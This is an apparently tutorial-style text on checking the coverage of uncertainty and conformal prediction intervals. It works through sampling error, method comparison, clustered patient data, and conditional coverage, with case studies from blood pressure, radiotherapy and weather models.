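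Suppose a conformal method with a 90% target is calibrated on 200 patients and tested on 200 others, and 170 of the test patients have readings inside their intervals. PICP is 0.85, and its ratio to the target is 0.944. The Wilson interval runs from 0.79 to 0.89, so these intervals probably cover less than 90%, and a doctor who uses them should know that. But the beta-binomial standard deviation is 3.0 percentage points, and a method that works correctly would have a PICP of 0.85 or less about one time in fifteen, so the result is weak evidence of a coding error or of a difference between the calibration and test patients. A PICP of 0.75 would be strong evidence of one or the other.

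Vovk showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true coverage of the intervals actually in use is no more than √(−ln δ/(2n)) below the target. For 1,000 calibration cases, a 90% target and δ = 0.05, this guarantees coverage of at least 86.1%. The exact Beta distribution gives a tighter bound of 88.4%. To have 95% confidence of covering at least 90%, an analyst would take the score with rank 916 instead of 901, which makes the intervals slightly wider.

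### Checking an implementation with repeated splits

Averaging the PICP over many calibration sets can distinguish a small coding error from an unlucky calibration set, which a single PICP cannot do. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend computing the scores of all held-out cases once, then repeatedly shuffling them into new calibration and test sets and computing the PICP for each split. The average over R splits should be close to k/(n + 1), with a standard deviation equal to the standard deviation of a single split's PICP divided by √R.

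The documentation of MAPIE, a Python package for conformal prediction, contains such a check with only six calibration cases, a target of 80% and about 1,000 splits. The rank is 7 × 0.8 = 5.6, rounded up to 6, so the average coverage should approach 6/7, or 85.7%, and it does. The standard deviation of coverage is 12 percentage points for a single split but only 0.4 points for the average over 1,000 splits.

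Using so few cases makes mistakes easy to see. A programmer who forgot the "+ 1" in the rank formula would select the fifth score instead of the sixth and get an average coverage of 71.4%. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, the same mistake would lower average coverage by 0.1 percentage points.

The sample code for this check in Angelopoulos and Bates's tutorial has a misplaced bracket, which makes it round the quantile level up to 1 and always select the largest calibration score. With 1,000 calibration cases, the average coverage would be 99.9% instead of 90%, so anyone who ran the check would notice.

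The check cannot test exchangeability, because coverage depends only on how the scores rank and shuffling makes every order equally likely. Temperatures from an ageing engine would pass the check after shuffling even though they drift, and detecting that drift requires splitting the data by time.

### Comparing two methods on the same test set

Researchers often rank methods by their calibration scores, and Pernot objected in 2023 that such rankings usually ignore sampling fluctuations. When two methods share a test set, the useful cases for comparing them are those that only one method covers. Comparing their separate confidence intervals is wrong because the same difficult patients tend to fall outside both methods' prediction intervals.

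Suppose methods A and B both have a 90% target and 1,000 test readings:

| | B covers | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A covers | 875 | 30 |
| A misses | 10 | 85 |

PICP is 0.905 for A and 0.885 for B, and both pass the test against the target. If the two methods had used separate test sets, the 2-percentage-point difference between them would be 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

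The 960 cases on which the methods agree contribute nothing to the difference. If both methods had the same true coverage, each of the other 40 would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. A split of 30 to 10 or worse happens with 40 fair coins only about 0.2% of the time. For larger counts, an analyst can use

z = (a − b)/√(a + b)

where a and b are the numbers of cases that only A and only B cover. Here z is 20/√40, or 3.2. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in coverage runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points.

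A significant difference in coverage does not show that one method is better, because both can be equally far from the target. For example, coverages of 93% and 87% are both 3 points from a 90% target. For conformal methods, the test compares two particular sets of intervals, and the methods that produced them may have the same average coverage over calibration sets. Comparing the methods themselves requires repeating the calibration with different calibration sets.

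The comparison needs the result for every test case. Two published ratios alone don't show whether the methods' results differed on 40 cases or on 200, and with 200 the same 2-point difference would give a z of only 1.4.

### Several measurements per person

The calculations so far assume that the test cases are independent, apart from sharing a calibration set. But medical data often contain many readings from each patient, as in the blood pressure study by Bench and colleagues. If a model's estimate of a patient's usual pressure is wrong, most of that patient's readings may fall outside their intervals.

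Let m be the number of readings per person and r the correlation between two readings from the same person. What matters here is the correlation of the ones and zeros in the count, not of the pressures themselves. Each person's count has m variances of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariances of rp(1 − p). The sum is mp(1 − p) multiplied by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, and the effective number of independent cases is N divided by it.

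Suppose the 1,000 readings in the earlier example, where the one-sigma ratio was 0.94, came from 100 patients with ten readings each, and r is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 readings carry as much information as about 270 independent ones. The standard error of the ratio rises from 0.022 to 0.041, which puts the ratio about 1.5 standard errors below 1 instead of 2.8. Chance can easily explain a difference of that size.

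More readings from the same patients would help little, because the effective number cannot exceed 333, the number of patients divided by r. Doubling the number of patients would double the effective number.

The beta-binomial variance has the same form because all N test cases of a conformal method share one calibration set, so they behave like one cluster with a correlation of 1/(n + 2). With 1,000 calibration cases, that correlation is only 0.001, but it doubles the variance when there are also 1,000 test cases.

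The formula assumes the same number of readings from each patient. When the numbers differ, an analyst can resample whole patients with replacement, recalculate the ratio each time and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. Resampling single readings would break up the clusters and make the standard error too small. Whole patients are also the right unit to resample when comparing two methods, because 30 readings that only method A covers are weak evidence if they all come from two patients.

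## Coverage ratios in a blood pressure study

The pulse recordings in the blood pressure study by Bench and colleagues are clustered by patient, with up to 400 from the same person. The study compared methods on two versions of the data, one in which the training data included every patient and one in which the test patients were new. Conformal prediction brought coverage close to its target in the first version, as expected, but moved one-sigma coverage further from the target in the second.

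### Two ways to split the patients

The recordings come from VitalDB, a database of patients monitored during surgery. A sensor in an artery measured their blood pressure while an optical sensor recorded their pulse. Bench and colleagues trained networks to estimate systolic and diastolic pressure from only a 10-second segment of the pulse signal, which has 1,250 values. Systolic pressure averages 115 mmHg in these data, with a standard deviation of 19 mmHg. Predicting the median for everyone gives an average error of 14.9 mmHg, so a useful network needs a clearly lower error.

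| Set | Segments, shared patients | Patients | Segments, new patients | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 418,986 | 1,293 | 416,880 | 1,158 |
| Validation | 40,673 | 1,293 | 32,400 | 90 |
| Calibration | 40,673 | 1,293 | 16,200 | 45 |
| Test | 51,720 | 1,293 | 57,600 | 144 |

In the shared-patient version, all 1,293 patients contribute segments to every set, which simulates a device that has already collected reference readings from its user. In the new-patient version, no patient appears in more than one set, which simulates using the device on someone new. The paper calls these versions "calib" and "calibfree", which is confusing because both have a calibration set.

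Blood pressure is much harder to estimate for patients who are not in the training data. The average systolic error is between 12.3 and 12.9 mmHg for these new patients, compared with between 8.4 and 10.6 mmHg for patients who also appear in it. For new patients, the networks are only about 15% better than predicting the median for everyone.

### The networks and methods

Bench and colleagues used one-dimensional versions of two networks originally designed for images. One is alexnet, a fairly simple network, and the other is xresnet1d50, a larger one that they call resnet. They combined each network with the following methods:

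- Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation trains a single network to output a Gaussian mean and variance for each pressure.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs such a network 50 times with some of its units randomly switched off. The total variance is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the predicted means.
- A deep ensemble combines five separately trained networks in the same way.
- Quantile regression outputs five quantiles of each pressure, including the pairs needed for one-sigma and two-sigma intervals.
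- Temperature scaling multiplies all predicted variances by one constant.
- Isotonic regression is the relabelling of quantiles that Kuleshov and colleagues proposed.
- Conformal prediction adjusts the interval bounds with the CQR score. Applied to the quantile network it is called CQR, and applied to the MAP network it is called CMAP.

Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and conformal prediction are the post-hoc corrections. The eighth technique, Venn-ABERS prediction, applies only to the study's other task, detecting an irregular heart rhythm called atrial fibrillation. That task has two possible answers, so it produces no prediction intervals.

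### Systolic results

Each cell below gives the one-sigma coverage ratio followed by the two-sigma ratio.

| Method | Alexnet, shared | Resnet, shared | Alexnet, new | Resnet, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.959 / 0.979 | 0.960 / 0.972 | 0.997 / 1.010 | 0.951 / 0.986 |
| CMAP | 1.002 / 0.997 | 1.001 / 1.001 | 0.917 / 0.995 | 0.863 / 0.998 |
| Quantile regression | 0.954 / 0.980 | 0.955 / 0.981 | 0.970 / 0.991 | 0.951 / 0.993 |
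| CQR | 0.994 / 0.998 | 0.982 / 0.999 | 0.890 / 0.996 | 0.891 / 0.992 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.973 / 0.983 | 1.085 / 1.008 | 0.981 / 0.998 | 0.987 / 1.001 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.025 / 1.002 | 1.107 / 1.015 | 0.990 / 1.004 | 1.000 / 1.005 |
| Deep ensemble with temperature scaling | 1.021 / 1.000 | 1.031 / 0.996 | 0.935 / 0.987 | 0.930 / 0.983 |

With shared patients, the one-sigma intervals from quantile regression cover about 65% of readings instead of 68%. The theory of Bai and colleagues predicts an error in this direction. Conformal correction moves the coverage ratio from 0.954 to 0.994 for alexnet and from 0.955 to 0.982 for resnet. The correction works because the calibration and test sets contain the same people. If a network is badly wrong about someone, that person's errors appear in both the calibration scores and the test.

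The correction is not perfect even here. If the segments were independent, the resnet ratio of 0.982 would be about four standard errors below 1, and CMAP's diastolic ratio of 1.020 for alexnet would be about four above. Segments from the same operation are unlikely to be independent, so the true standard errors are probably larger. Either way, a 2% error in one-sigma coverage hardly matters in practice.

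With resnet, Monte Carlo dropout and the deep ensemble produce intervals that are too wide for shared patients, probably because averaging makes the predictions more accurate without reducing the predicted variances. The average error falls from 9.28 mmHg for one network to 8.64 mmHg for five, but the ensemble's variance is the average of its members' variances plus the variance of their predictions. Heavy-tailed errors may also contribute, since the one-sigma ratios are much further above 1 than the two-sigma ratios.

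With new patients, all the uncorrected methods have one-sigma ratios between 0.951 and 1.000. Conformal correction lowers the alexnet quantile ratio from 0.970 to 0.890, so coverage falls from 66% to 61%. It also lowers coverage with resnet and CMAP, and temperature scaling lowers coverage too.

The two-sigma ratios for systolic pressure stay close to 1 after conformal correction, but for diastolic pressure the correction can affect both the narrower and the wider intervals. For alexnet, CQR lowers the diastolic one-sigma ratio from 0.988 to 0.929 and the two-sigma ratio from 0.996 to 0.972. At a two-sigma ratio of 0.972, 7.2% of readings fall outside their intervals instead of the nominal 4.6%.

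### Different measures favour different methods

Bench and colleagues report other measures besides the coverage ratio. The mean absolute error (MAE) measures the accuracy of the predictions. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole predicted distribution with the observed value. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) sorts the test cases into 15 groups by predicted uncertainty and compares the predicted and actual size of the errors in each group. Lower is better for all three. The table gives systolic results for resnet with shared patients.

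| Method | Ratio, 1σ | MAE (mmHg) | CRPS (mmHg) | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.960 | 9.28 | 6.63 | 0.133 |
| CMAP, 1σ | **1.001** | 9.28 | 6.62 | 0.073 |
| CQR, 1σ | 0.982 | 9.38 | 6.72 | 0.093 |
| Quantile regression, 1σ, with temperature scaling | 1.041 | 9.38 | 6.71 | **0.027** |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.085 | **8.38** | **5.99** | 0.062 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.107 | 8.64 | 6.18 | 0.103 |
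| Deep ensemble with temperature scaling | 1.031 | 8.64 | 6.16 | 0.082 |

CMAP has the best coverage ratio. Monte Carlo dropout has the best accuracy and CRPS, but its one-sigma intervals cover 74% of readings instead of 68%. Quantile regression with temperature scaling has the lowest ENCE but is among the least accurate methods.

The CRPS ranking mostly reflects accuracy. Across both networks and both versions of the data, the systolic CRPS is between 0.70 and 0.72 times the MAE. For Gaussian predictions with the right standard deviation, the factor would be 0.71. Correcting the interval widths therefore has very little effect on the CRPS. Temperature scaling moves the deep ensemble's coverage ratio from 1.107 to 1.031, but its CRPS improves only from 6.18 to 6.16.

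When the datasets share patients, a poor coverage ratio is easy to correct after training, unlike a large prediction error, so a user could reasonably start with the most accurate method and then correct its intervals. Bench and colleagues applied conformal prediction only to MAP and quantile regression, so their tables do not show how well it would have worked with Monte Carlo dropout.

The measures sometimes agree. For resnet on new patients, the deep ensemble has the best one-sigma ratio, MAE, CRPS and ENCE for systolic pressure. Its ratio is 1.000, but its MAE is 12.32 mmHg. If the errors are Gaussian, their standard deviation is about 15 mmHg, so a typical one-sigma interval would extend about 15 mmHg either side of the prediction, which is too wide to be of much use to a doctor.

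Bench and colleagues chose their best methods by ENCE averaged over the two pressures. For shared patients, these were alexnet quantile regression with isotonic regression or temperature scaling, and resnet quantile regression with temperature scaling. They also plotted each prediction's error against its uncertainty and found poor reliability at small scales for every method. In general, they advise choosing a method by how reliable its uncertainties are within groups and at small scales, weighed against its accuracy.

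### Why correction lowered coverage for new patients

Bench and colleagues call the drop in coverage "unexpected behaviour", especially for CQR. They suggest that the calibration and test patients may not be similar enough, and mention a possible implementation problem. Because of these doubts, they draw no firm conclusions about which method works best for new patients.

A simple coding error is unlikely because the same conformal methods work well with shared patients, and temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which use different formulas, also lower the coverage for new patients. The deep ensemble's one-sigma ratio for alexnet falls from 0.990 to 0.935 with temperature scaling and to 0.930 with isotonic regression. All these corrections use the same calibration data.

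Conformal correction narrowed the intervals, which happens only when they cover too many of the calibration readings. The networks' errors on the 45 calibration patients must therefore have been smaller than the intervals implied. After correction, the alexnet quantile intervals have about the right coverage for those patients but cover only 61% of the test readings. If the errors are Gaussian, the test patients' errors are about 17% larger than the calibration patients', relative to the width of the intervals.

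The calibration patients are probably the unusual group, because intervals learned from 1,158 training patients had nearly the right coverage for the 144 test patients before correction. The calibration group is also the smallest in the study, with 45 patients, so a few people can easily change its average.

The small number of patients could also explain why the systolic two-sigma ratio hardly moved. The two-sigma target allows 4.6% of the 16,200 calibration segments, or 739, to fall outside their intervals. Each patient contributes 360 segments, so two patients with consistently large errors would account for nearly all of the 739. They could keep the two-sigma intervals wide even if the networks did unusually well on the other 43 patients.

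A calculation that is not in the paper gives an upper limit on how much of the shortfall could be due to chance. It assumes that each patient's segments are either all inside their intervals or all outside them, which leaves only 45 independent calibration cases and 144 independent test cases. The beta-binomial formula then gives the one-sigma ratio a standard deviation of about 0.11. The CQR ratios of 0.890 and 0.891 are about one standard deviation below 1, and the lowest ratio, 0.863 for CMAP, is 1.2 standard deviations below.

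At two sigma, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.036. This is larger than the biggest diastolic shortfall, which is 0.031.

The agreement between the two networks adds little evidence of a systematic problem. Both use the same 45 calibration patients and the same 144 test patients, so if the calibration patients happen to be easy to predict, both networks will probably have intervals that are too narrow. For the same reason, the four low systolic ratios in the table are closer to one independent observation than to four.

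In reality, a patient's segments do not all fall inside or outside their prediction intervals together, so the true standard deviation is smaller than 0.11. It depends on r, the correlation in coverage between two segments from the same patient. The table uses the design effect for both the calibration and the test patients.

| r | Standard deviation of the one-sigma ratio | Shortfall of 0.110 in standard deviations |
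|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.064 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.0 |

If the segments were independent, chance could not explain the shortfall. The shortfall is within two standard deviations only if r is at least 0.22.

The published errors allow a rough estimate of r. For a single resnet, the average systolic error is 9.28 mmHg for shared patients and 12.41 mmHg for new ones. This suggests that a large part of a new patient's error is a constant offset, which the network can learn if it has seen the patient before. If such offsets made up half of the error variance and the errors were Gaussian, r would be about 0.15. The shortfall would then be 2.4 standard deviations, which is unlikely by chance alone. But patients also differ in how much their errors scatter, which would raise r. Chance could therefore explain most of the shortfall, although the published figures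 do not rule out a systematic difference between the two groups of patients.

The way the patients were divided could have produced such a difference. Bench and colleagues kept the test set of an existing benchmark and took their calibration patients from its training set. The test patients have 400 segments each and the calibration patients 360, so the benchmark's creators did not treat the two groups the same way. The paper gives age, sex and blood pressure only for each version of the data as a whole, so readers cannot tell whether the 45 calibration patients are typical.

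Reshuffling the patients would help show whether chance explains the shortfall. The 189 calibration and test patients could be divided at random many times into groups of 45 and 144, without retraining the networks, because none of these patients were used for training. The average ratio would return to about 1 whatever caused the original shortfall, so the useful result would be how often a random division gives a ratio of 0.890 or lower. If one division in five did, chance would be a sufficient explanation, but if only one in a thousand did, the original groups would almost certainly differ in some systematic way.

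### Calibrating by patient

Segments pooled from several patients are usually not exchangeable, because segments from the same patient resemble each other more than segments from different patients do. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) address this problem for grouped data and repeated measurements in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. They replace ordinary exchangeability with a hierarchical form and extend conformal prediction to it.

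Researchers distinguish between predicting for a new group and predicting the next observation from a known group, according to the review of earlier work in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026). The two versions of the blood pressure data correspond to these two problems. A good result with shared patients is therefore evidence about further readings from the same people, but it does not show that the intervals will work for anyone else.

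Bench and colleagues pooled the segments of all calibration patients, so the usual guarantee does not strictly apply to new patients. But pooling alone could have lowered the average coverage only slightly. Suppose the 45 calibration patients and one new patient are exchangeable, and each has the same number of segments. Pooling sets the correction Q so that at least 68.26% of the calibration scores are at or below it. The calibration patients contribute 45 of every 46 segments, so at least 68.26% × 45/46, or 66.8%, of all 46 patients' scores are at or below Q.

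Let Q* be the smallest value with at least 66.8% of all 46 patients' scores at or below it. Q* depends on all 46 patients in the same way, so on average at least 66.8% of the new patient's scores are at or below it. The same is true of Q, because Q* can't be larger than Q. The expected coverage ratio is therefore at least 45/46, or 0.978. Pooling can explain a shortfall of about 0.02, but the remaining 0.09 must come from chance in the choice of patients or from a systematic difference between the groups.

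Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, avoid pooling. Their networks predict the radiation dose throughout the body of a patient with head and neck cancer, as a three-dimensional map of small cubes called voxels. Treating each voxel as a calibration case would give a misleadingly large sample size, because only the patients are exchangeable. The researchers therefore reduce each patient to a single score, in one of two ways.

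One score is the patient's largest error in any voxel. With a 90% target, the resulting intervals have at least a 90% probability of containing the true dose in every voxel of a new patient. A large error in a single voxel can make these intervals very wide. In the treated region, their median width was 45.5 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose), although the predictions were limited to a range of 80 Gy.

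The other score is the 90% quantile of the patient's voxel errors. It guarantees at least a 90% probability that the intervals cover at least 90% of a new patient's voxels. Using this score reduced the median interval width in the treated region to 17.9 Gy, and calibrating that region separately reduced it to 8.6 Gy.

Brodeur and colleagues randomly divided 100 patients who were not used for training into 50 calibration and 50 test patients, and repeated this 25 times. Average coverage was between 89% and 91% for all their methods, with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points between divisions. This is close to the standard deviation of 5.9 points that the beta-binomial formula gives for groups of this size. A single division this small is weak evidence about a method, because one that works correctly will often have a coverage of 84% or 96%.

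The same approach would work for blood pressure. An analyst could take the 68.26% quantile of each calibration patient's 360 scores and sort the 45 results. For a 90% guarantee, the correction would be the 42nd smallest result, because 46 × 0.9 is 41.4, which rounds up to 42. With a probability of at least 90%, the corrected intervals would cover at least 68.26% of a new patient's segments.

This requirement is stricter than the study's, which lets high coverage for some patients make up for low coverage for others. The intervals would have to be wider, and the coverage ratio over all segments would usually be above 1. But the requirement is closer to what a patient wants from a device, since it limits how often the intervals may fail for one person.

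Lee and colleagues show that, if the repeated measurements within a group are independent, conformal methods can also control how much the miss rate varies. In their simulations, this made the intervals noticeably wider only when the underlying model was poor.

### A larger shortfall in a weather model

The blood pressure ratios fell by up to 0.09, but *PRecover 1.0* reports a much larger failure, with a coverage ratio of about 0.5. Its CQR intervals had a 90% target and covered only 43% to 48% of the true values for the rate of heterogeneous ice nucleation, in which ice forms on particles in the air.

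The researchers replaced CQR with plain split conformal prediction for this process, and coverage rose to 83.4% for instantaneous rates and 92.3% for rates accumulated over ten minutes. Their average PICP of 88.09% for instantaneous rates includes the replacement result, and would have been about 84% with the original CQR result.

The researchers suspect that the neural network predicted the upper and lower quantiles poorly. That alone cannot explain the low coverage because, as Brodeur and colleagues also note, the conformal guarantee holds even for a poor model. Poor quantile predictions should have produced very wide intervals, not 45% coverage.

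The calibration set was also very large, with 1.25 million samples, but they came from only six days of simulated weather and so were far from independent. If they had been independent, coverage would have varied by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even if all samples from the same day had had identical scores, the chance of covering fewer than half of the seven test days would have been only about 5%.

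The cause must therefore be either a coding error or a difference between the calibration and test cases. The paper's methods suggest several possible differences. One is that the calibration samples came from the same simulations as the training data, so they may include training cases or close neighbours of them. If the network overfitted those cases, its calibration errors would have been too small, and the intervals would have been too narrow for new cases. The researchers would then be partly right to blame the network, but only because the calibration set was not fully separate from the training set.

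The weather may also have differed between the calibration days, in 2022, and the test days, in 2023. The network did not receive the number of active ice-forming particles, which strongly affects this process, so the relation between its inputs and the true rate could differ from one day to the next.

Another possible cause is the separate model that first predicts where ice nucleation is happening, because only those places get an interval. This model was unreliable for ice nucleation, with an F₁ score (a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1) of at most 0.39. If it made different kinds of mistakes in 2022 and 2023, the calibration and test cases would differ too.

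Split conformal prediction did better, so whatever went wrong did not affect all conformal methods equally. This does not make it the safer choice in general. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026), an earlier comparison on the same kind of data, found that the coverage of split conformal prediction depended strongly on the size of the true rate and that its intervals were unreliable for large rates. CQR adapted better to the varying errors.

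Checking coverage on the calibration, validation and test data in turn would narrow down the cause. CQR intervals must cover at least 90% of the samples used to calibrate them, so a lower figure would indicate a coding error. If they pass, the next check is coverage on the validation days, which are also from 2022 but were not used for training or calibration. Low coverage there would suggest overfitting or too few calibration days. If coverage is about 90% on the validation days and drops only on the 2023 test days, the most likely cause is a change between the two years.

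## Coverage within groups and for single cases

Even if the calibration and test cases come from the same population, a coverage ratio of 1 can hide large errors in coverage. Suppose a weather service forecasts tomorrow's temperature for a coastal town and an inland town. Its forecast errors are Gaussian with mean zero in both towns, with a standard deviation of 1 °C on the coast and 3 °C inland. The service puts an interval of ±h °C around every forecast and chooses h so that overall coverage matches the target.

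The interval covers a share 2Φ(h) − 1 of days on the coast and 2Φ(h/3) − 1 inland. If each town has the same number of forecasts, average coverage is 68.27% when h is about 1.76 °C and 95.45% when h is about 5.07 °C.

| Town | Coverage, 1σ target | Ratio | Coverage, 2σ target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 92% | 1.35 | 100% | 1.05 |
| Inland | 44% | 0.65 | 91% | 0.95 |
| Both | 68.27% | 1.00 | 95.45% | 1.00 |

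At two sigma, 9.1% of inland temperatures fall outside their intervals, twice the intended share, while almost no coastal temperatures do. The inland ratio of 0.95 makes the inland problem look small.

Given enough calibration data, split conformal prediction with absolute errors as scores would produce this same constant interval, and its guarantee would hold. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, give a similar example in which the noise varies with the input but the model assumes one average noise level. Its 68% intervals have a PICP of 0.65, which is close enough to 0.68 that PICP doesn't reveal the problem. They add that users of some methods can adjust a noise setting until PICP on held-out data is right. A good PICP on similar test data is then to be expected.

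### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

The service's guarantee would be more useful if it held for each input separately. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution. If the inputs vary continuously, a method with that guarantee must give intervals of infinite expected width at almost every input.

The reason is that calibration data give no information about regions that contain none of them. Take one patient and a region around that patient's inputs so small that only one patient in a million falls in it. With 1,000 calibration patients, there is a 99.9% chance that the region contains none of them. The calibration data then look the same whether outcomes in the region cluster tightly or spread over an enormous range. The coverage guarantee has to hold in both cases, so the interval has to be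 wide enough for both. Because there is no limit to how far the outcomes might spread, there is no limit to how wide the interval might have to be. Blood pressure has physical limits, but using them would be an assumption about the distribution.

The proofs show that no method can guarantee the right coverage for every patient from a finite sample without assumptions. Intervals can still happen to have this coverage, as they would if the model's quantiles matched the true ones.

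In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) looked for a compromise between average coverage and coverage for every input. One option is to require the target coverage, 1 − α, in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without specifying the groups. A crude way to achieve this is to use intervals that miss at most αδ of all cases. A group with a share of at least δ then cannot have a miss rate above α, even if every miss occurs in it. To cover 90% in every group that contains at least a tenth of the population, an analyst would aim for 99% overall. With Gaussian errors, this makes the intervals 57% wider than ordinary 90% intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do much better.

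### Calibrating groups separately

Coverage within groups is much easier to guarantee if the analyst names the groups in advance. The weather service could run split conformal prediction separately on the coastal and inland errors. If the cases within each town are exchangeable, the rank argument applies to each town. With enough data, the one-sigma half-widths would be about 1 °C for the coastal town and 3 °C for the inland town, and both ratios would be close to 1.

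The service must be able to assign a new case to its group when it issues the interval, and it must not use the calibration errors to choose the groups. If an analyst defined a group as the days with small calibration errors, a new day would not be exchangeable with the days in that group.

Each group also needs enough calibration cases of its own. Dividing 1,000 cases evenly among ten groups leaves 100 in each, which roughly triples the chance variation in coverage. In the blood pressure study, calibrating separately for each new patient would have been impossible because new patients had no earlier reference readings.

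Groups can also overlap. A 70-year-old with diabetes belongs to both the over-65 group and the diabetes group, and the two calibrations may give different intervals. Using the wider one keeps the guarantee for both groups but usually covers more than the target. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès offer a more flexible method that replaces the single correction Q with a function of the inputs, fitted with the pinball loss. The analyst must still choose the type of function, and the guarantee covers only the groups or changes in population that this choice can represent. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) warns against presenting such methods as robust to changes in the data without further assumptions.

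### Intervals that adapt without named groups

The important groups are often unknown in advance, so researchers try to make intervals wider where the data are noisier. *PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 17 public datasets, each divided into subgroups at natural breaks in one input. None of the methods used the subgroups for training or calibration. All of them reached the 90% target overall on every dataset, but split conformal prediction fell short of it in several subgroups. A version that divides each error by an estimate of its local size kept its coverage in the subgroups.

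The researchers' own method fits models to resampled data and stretches the resulting intervals by a common factor. When they instead extended both ends of each interval by a constant, coverage of house prices in Miami fell below the target for houses larger than 2,850 square feet. The factor widened the intervals for these houses enough because their intervals were already wide before the correction. The same choice between adding and multiplying arises when conformal prediction corrects a Gaussian model.

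However, their main comparison averages coverage across the subgroups within each dataset, so high coverage in one subgroup can offset low coverage in another.

CQR also lets the width vary, but the width may not vary with the noise. Zou, Zhu and Nan (2026), in *Conformalized Percentile Interval*, simulated an outcome whose noise was small when one of five inputs was near the middle of its range and large near both ends. They used 2,000 training cases, 300 calibration cases and a 90% target, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. CQR covered 89.9% of outcomes overall, but coverage fell well below 80% near both ends of that input's range, and the widths did not match the noise level.

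Zou and colleagues propose estimating the whole distribution of the outcome for each input and calibrating the lower and upper percentiles separately. Their method was steadier, but its coverage still varied from 84% in the lowest fifth of the range to 97% in the middle fifth. They prove that coverage approaches the target at almost every input if the estimated distribution approaches the true one. This is consistent with the impossibility results because it depends on that condition and gives no guarantee for a finite sample.

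### Checking local coverage

Since no guarantee is available for every input, analysts have to look for poor local coverage in test data. The method that Pernot calls local coverage probability has four steps:

1. Choose a variable, such as the predicted value, the stated uncertainty or an input, and sort the test cases by it.
2. Divide the cases into groups of equal size, which may overlap.
3. Calculate the PICP of each group, with its confidence interval, at each target level.
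4. Plot the results against the variable and look for a trend.

Pernot uses between two and fifteen groups, aiming for about 150 cases in each. If there are fewer than five groups, a sliding window replaces them. A small group can easily pass the test, so a steady trend across groups can be more informative than any single result.

The zero-point energies, which have an overall PICP of 0.92 against a target of 0.95, are an example with only 99 molecules. Pernot moved a window containing half of the molecules from the smallest stated uncertainties to the largest, and PICP rose from 0.84 to 1. The small uncertainties therefore seem too small and the large ones too large.

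These figures imply that all eight misses were in the half of the molecules with smaller uncertainties. If misses were equally likely for every molecule, all eight would fall in the same half about once in 200 times. Pernot tried three variables, which weakens the evidence a little, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

Sorting by the calculated energy gave a smaller rise, from 0.89 to 0.96. The trend was weaker still for the share of heteroatoms, the atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. Bakowies and von Lilienfeld had used this share to build their uncertainty model, so one would expect the intervals to work best for it, and an analyst who checked only this variable would have seen little wrong.

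### Coverage by width and coverage by input

Stated uncertainty determines the width of an interval, so the trend from 0.84 to 1 also shows how coverage changes with width. In 2023 Pernot gave separate names to two kinds of local calibration. Consistency means that the uncertainties are right whatever their size, and adaptivity means that they are right across the inputs.

A method can have either property without the other. The weather service's intervals all have the same width, so grouping them by width gives a single group with a ratio of 1. The intervals are consistent but not adaptive, and only grouping by town shows the error. The uncertainties in one of Pernot's synthetic datasets, which has 5,000 cases, are also consistent but not adaptive. They are all equal and correct on average, and they pass every check that does not involve an input.

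Grouping by width remains useful when widths vary, because a user sees the width and is likely to trust a narrow interval more. It also doesn't require the inputs, which published results often leave out.

### Estimating conditional coverage with a fitted model

Checking coverage by group becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Cutting each of eight inputs into three ranges gives 6,561 groups. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, instead train a classifier to predict from the inputs whether an interval will contain the observation. If coverage equals the target for every input, no classifier can do better than always predicting the target coverage as the probability, so a classifier that does better is evidence that coverage differs from the target for some inputs.

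The improvement is called the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT). Its simplest version, L₁-ERT, estimates the average absolute gap between the coverage at each input and the target. Let Z be 1 for a covered case and 0 for a missed one. A case contributes Z minus the target if the classifier predicts coverage above the target, and the target minus Z if it predicts coverage below. L₁-ERT is the average of these contributions.

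For the two towns at one sigma, a good classifier would predict high coverage on the coast and low coverage inland. Coastal days would contribute 0.92 − 0.68 on average and inland days 0.68 − 0.44, so L₁-ERT would be about 0.24. The classifier only has to predict correctly whether coverage is above or below the target, so this version is easier to estimate than one that uses squared gaps.

A classifier applied to its own training cases would already have learned which ones were misses. Braun and colleagues therefore split the test data into five parts and evaluate each part with a classifier trained on the other four. An imperfect classifier detects only some of the errors, so the estimate is never too high, apart from sampling error.

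The test of the measure used simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the noise. Split conformal prediction produced one set of intervals, all of the same width. The other set used the true quantiles, so it had perfect conditional coverage. The table gives results for 1,500 test cases.

| Measure | Constant width | True quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| L₁-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Average gap across clusters of similar inputs | 0.016 | 0.014 |
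| Coverage in the worst slice of the input space | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Measure grouped by true outcome | 0.341 | 0.186 |

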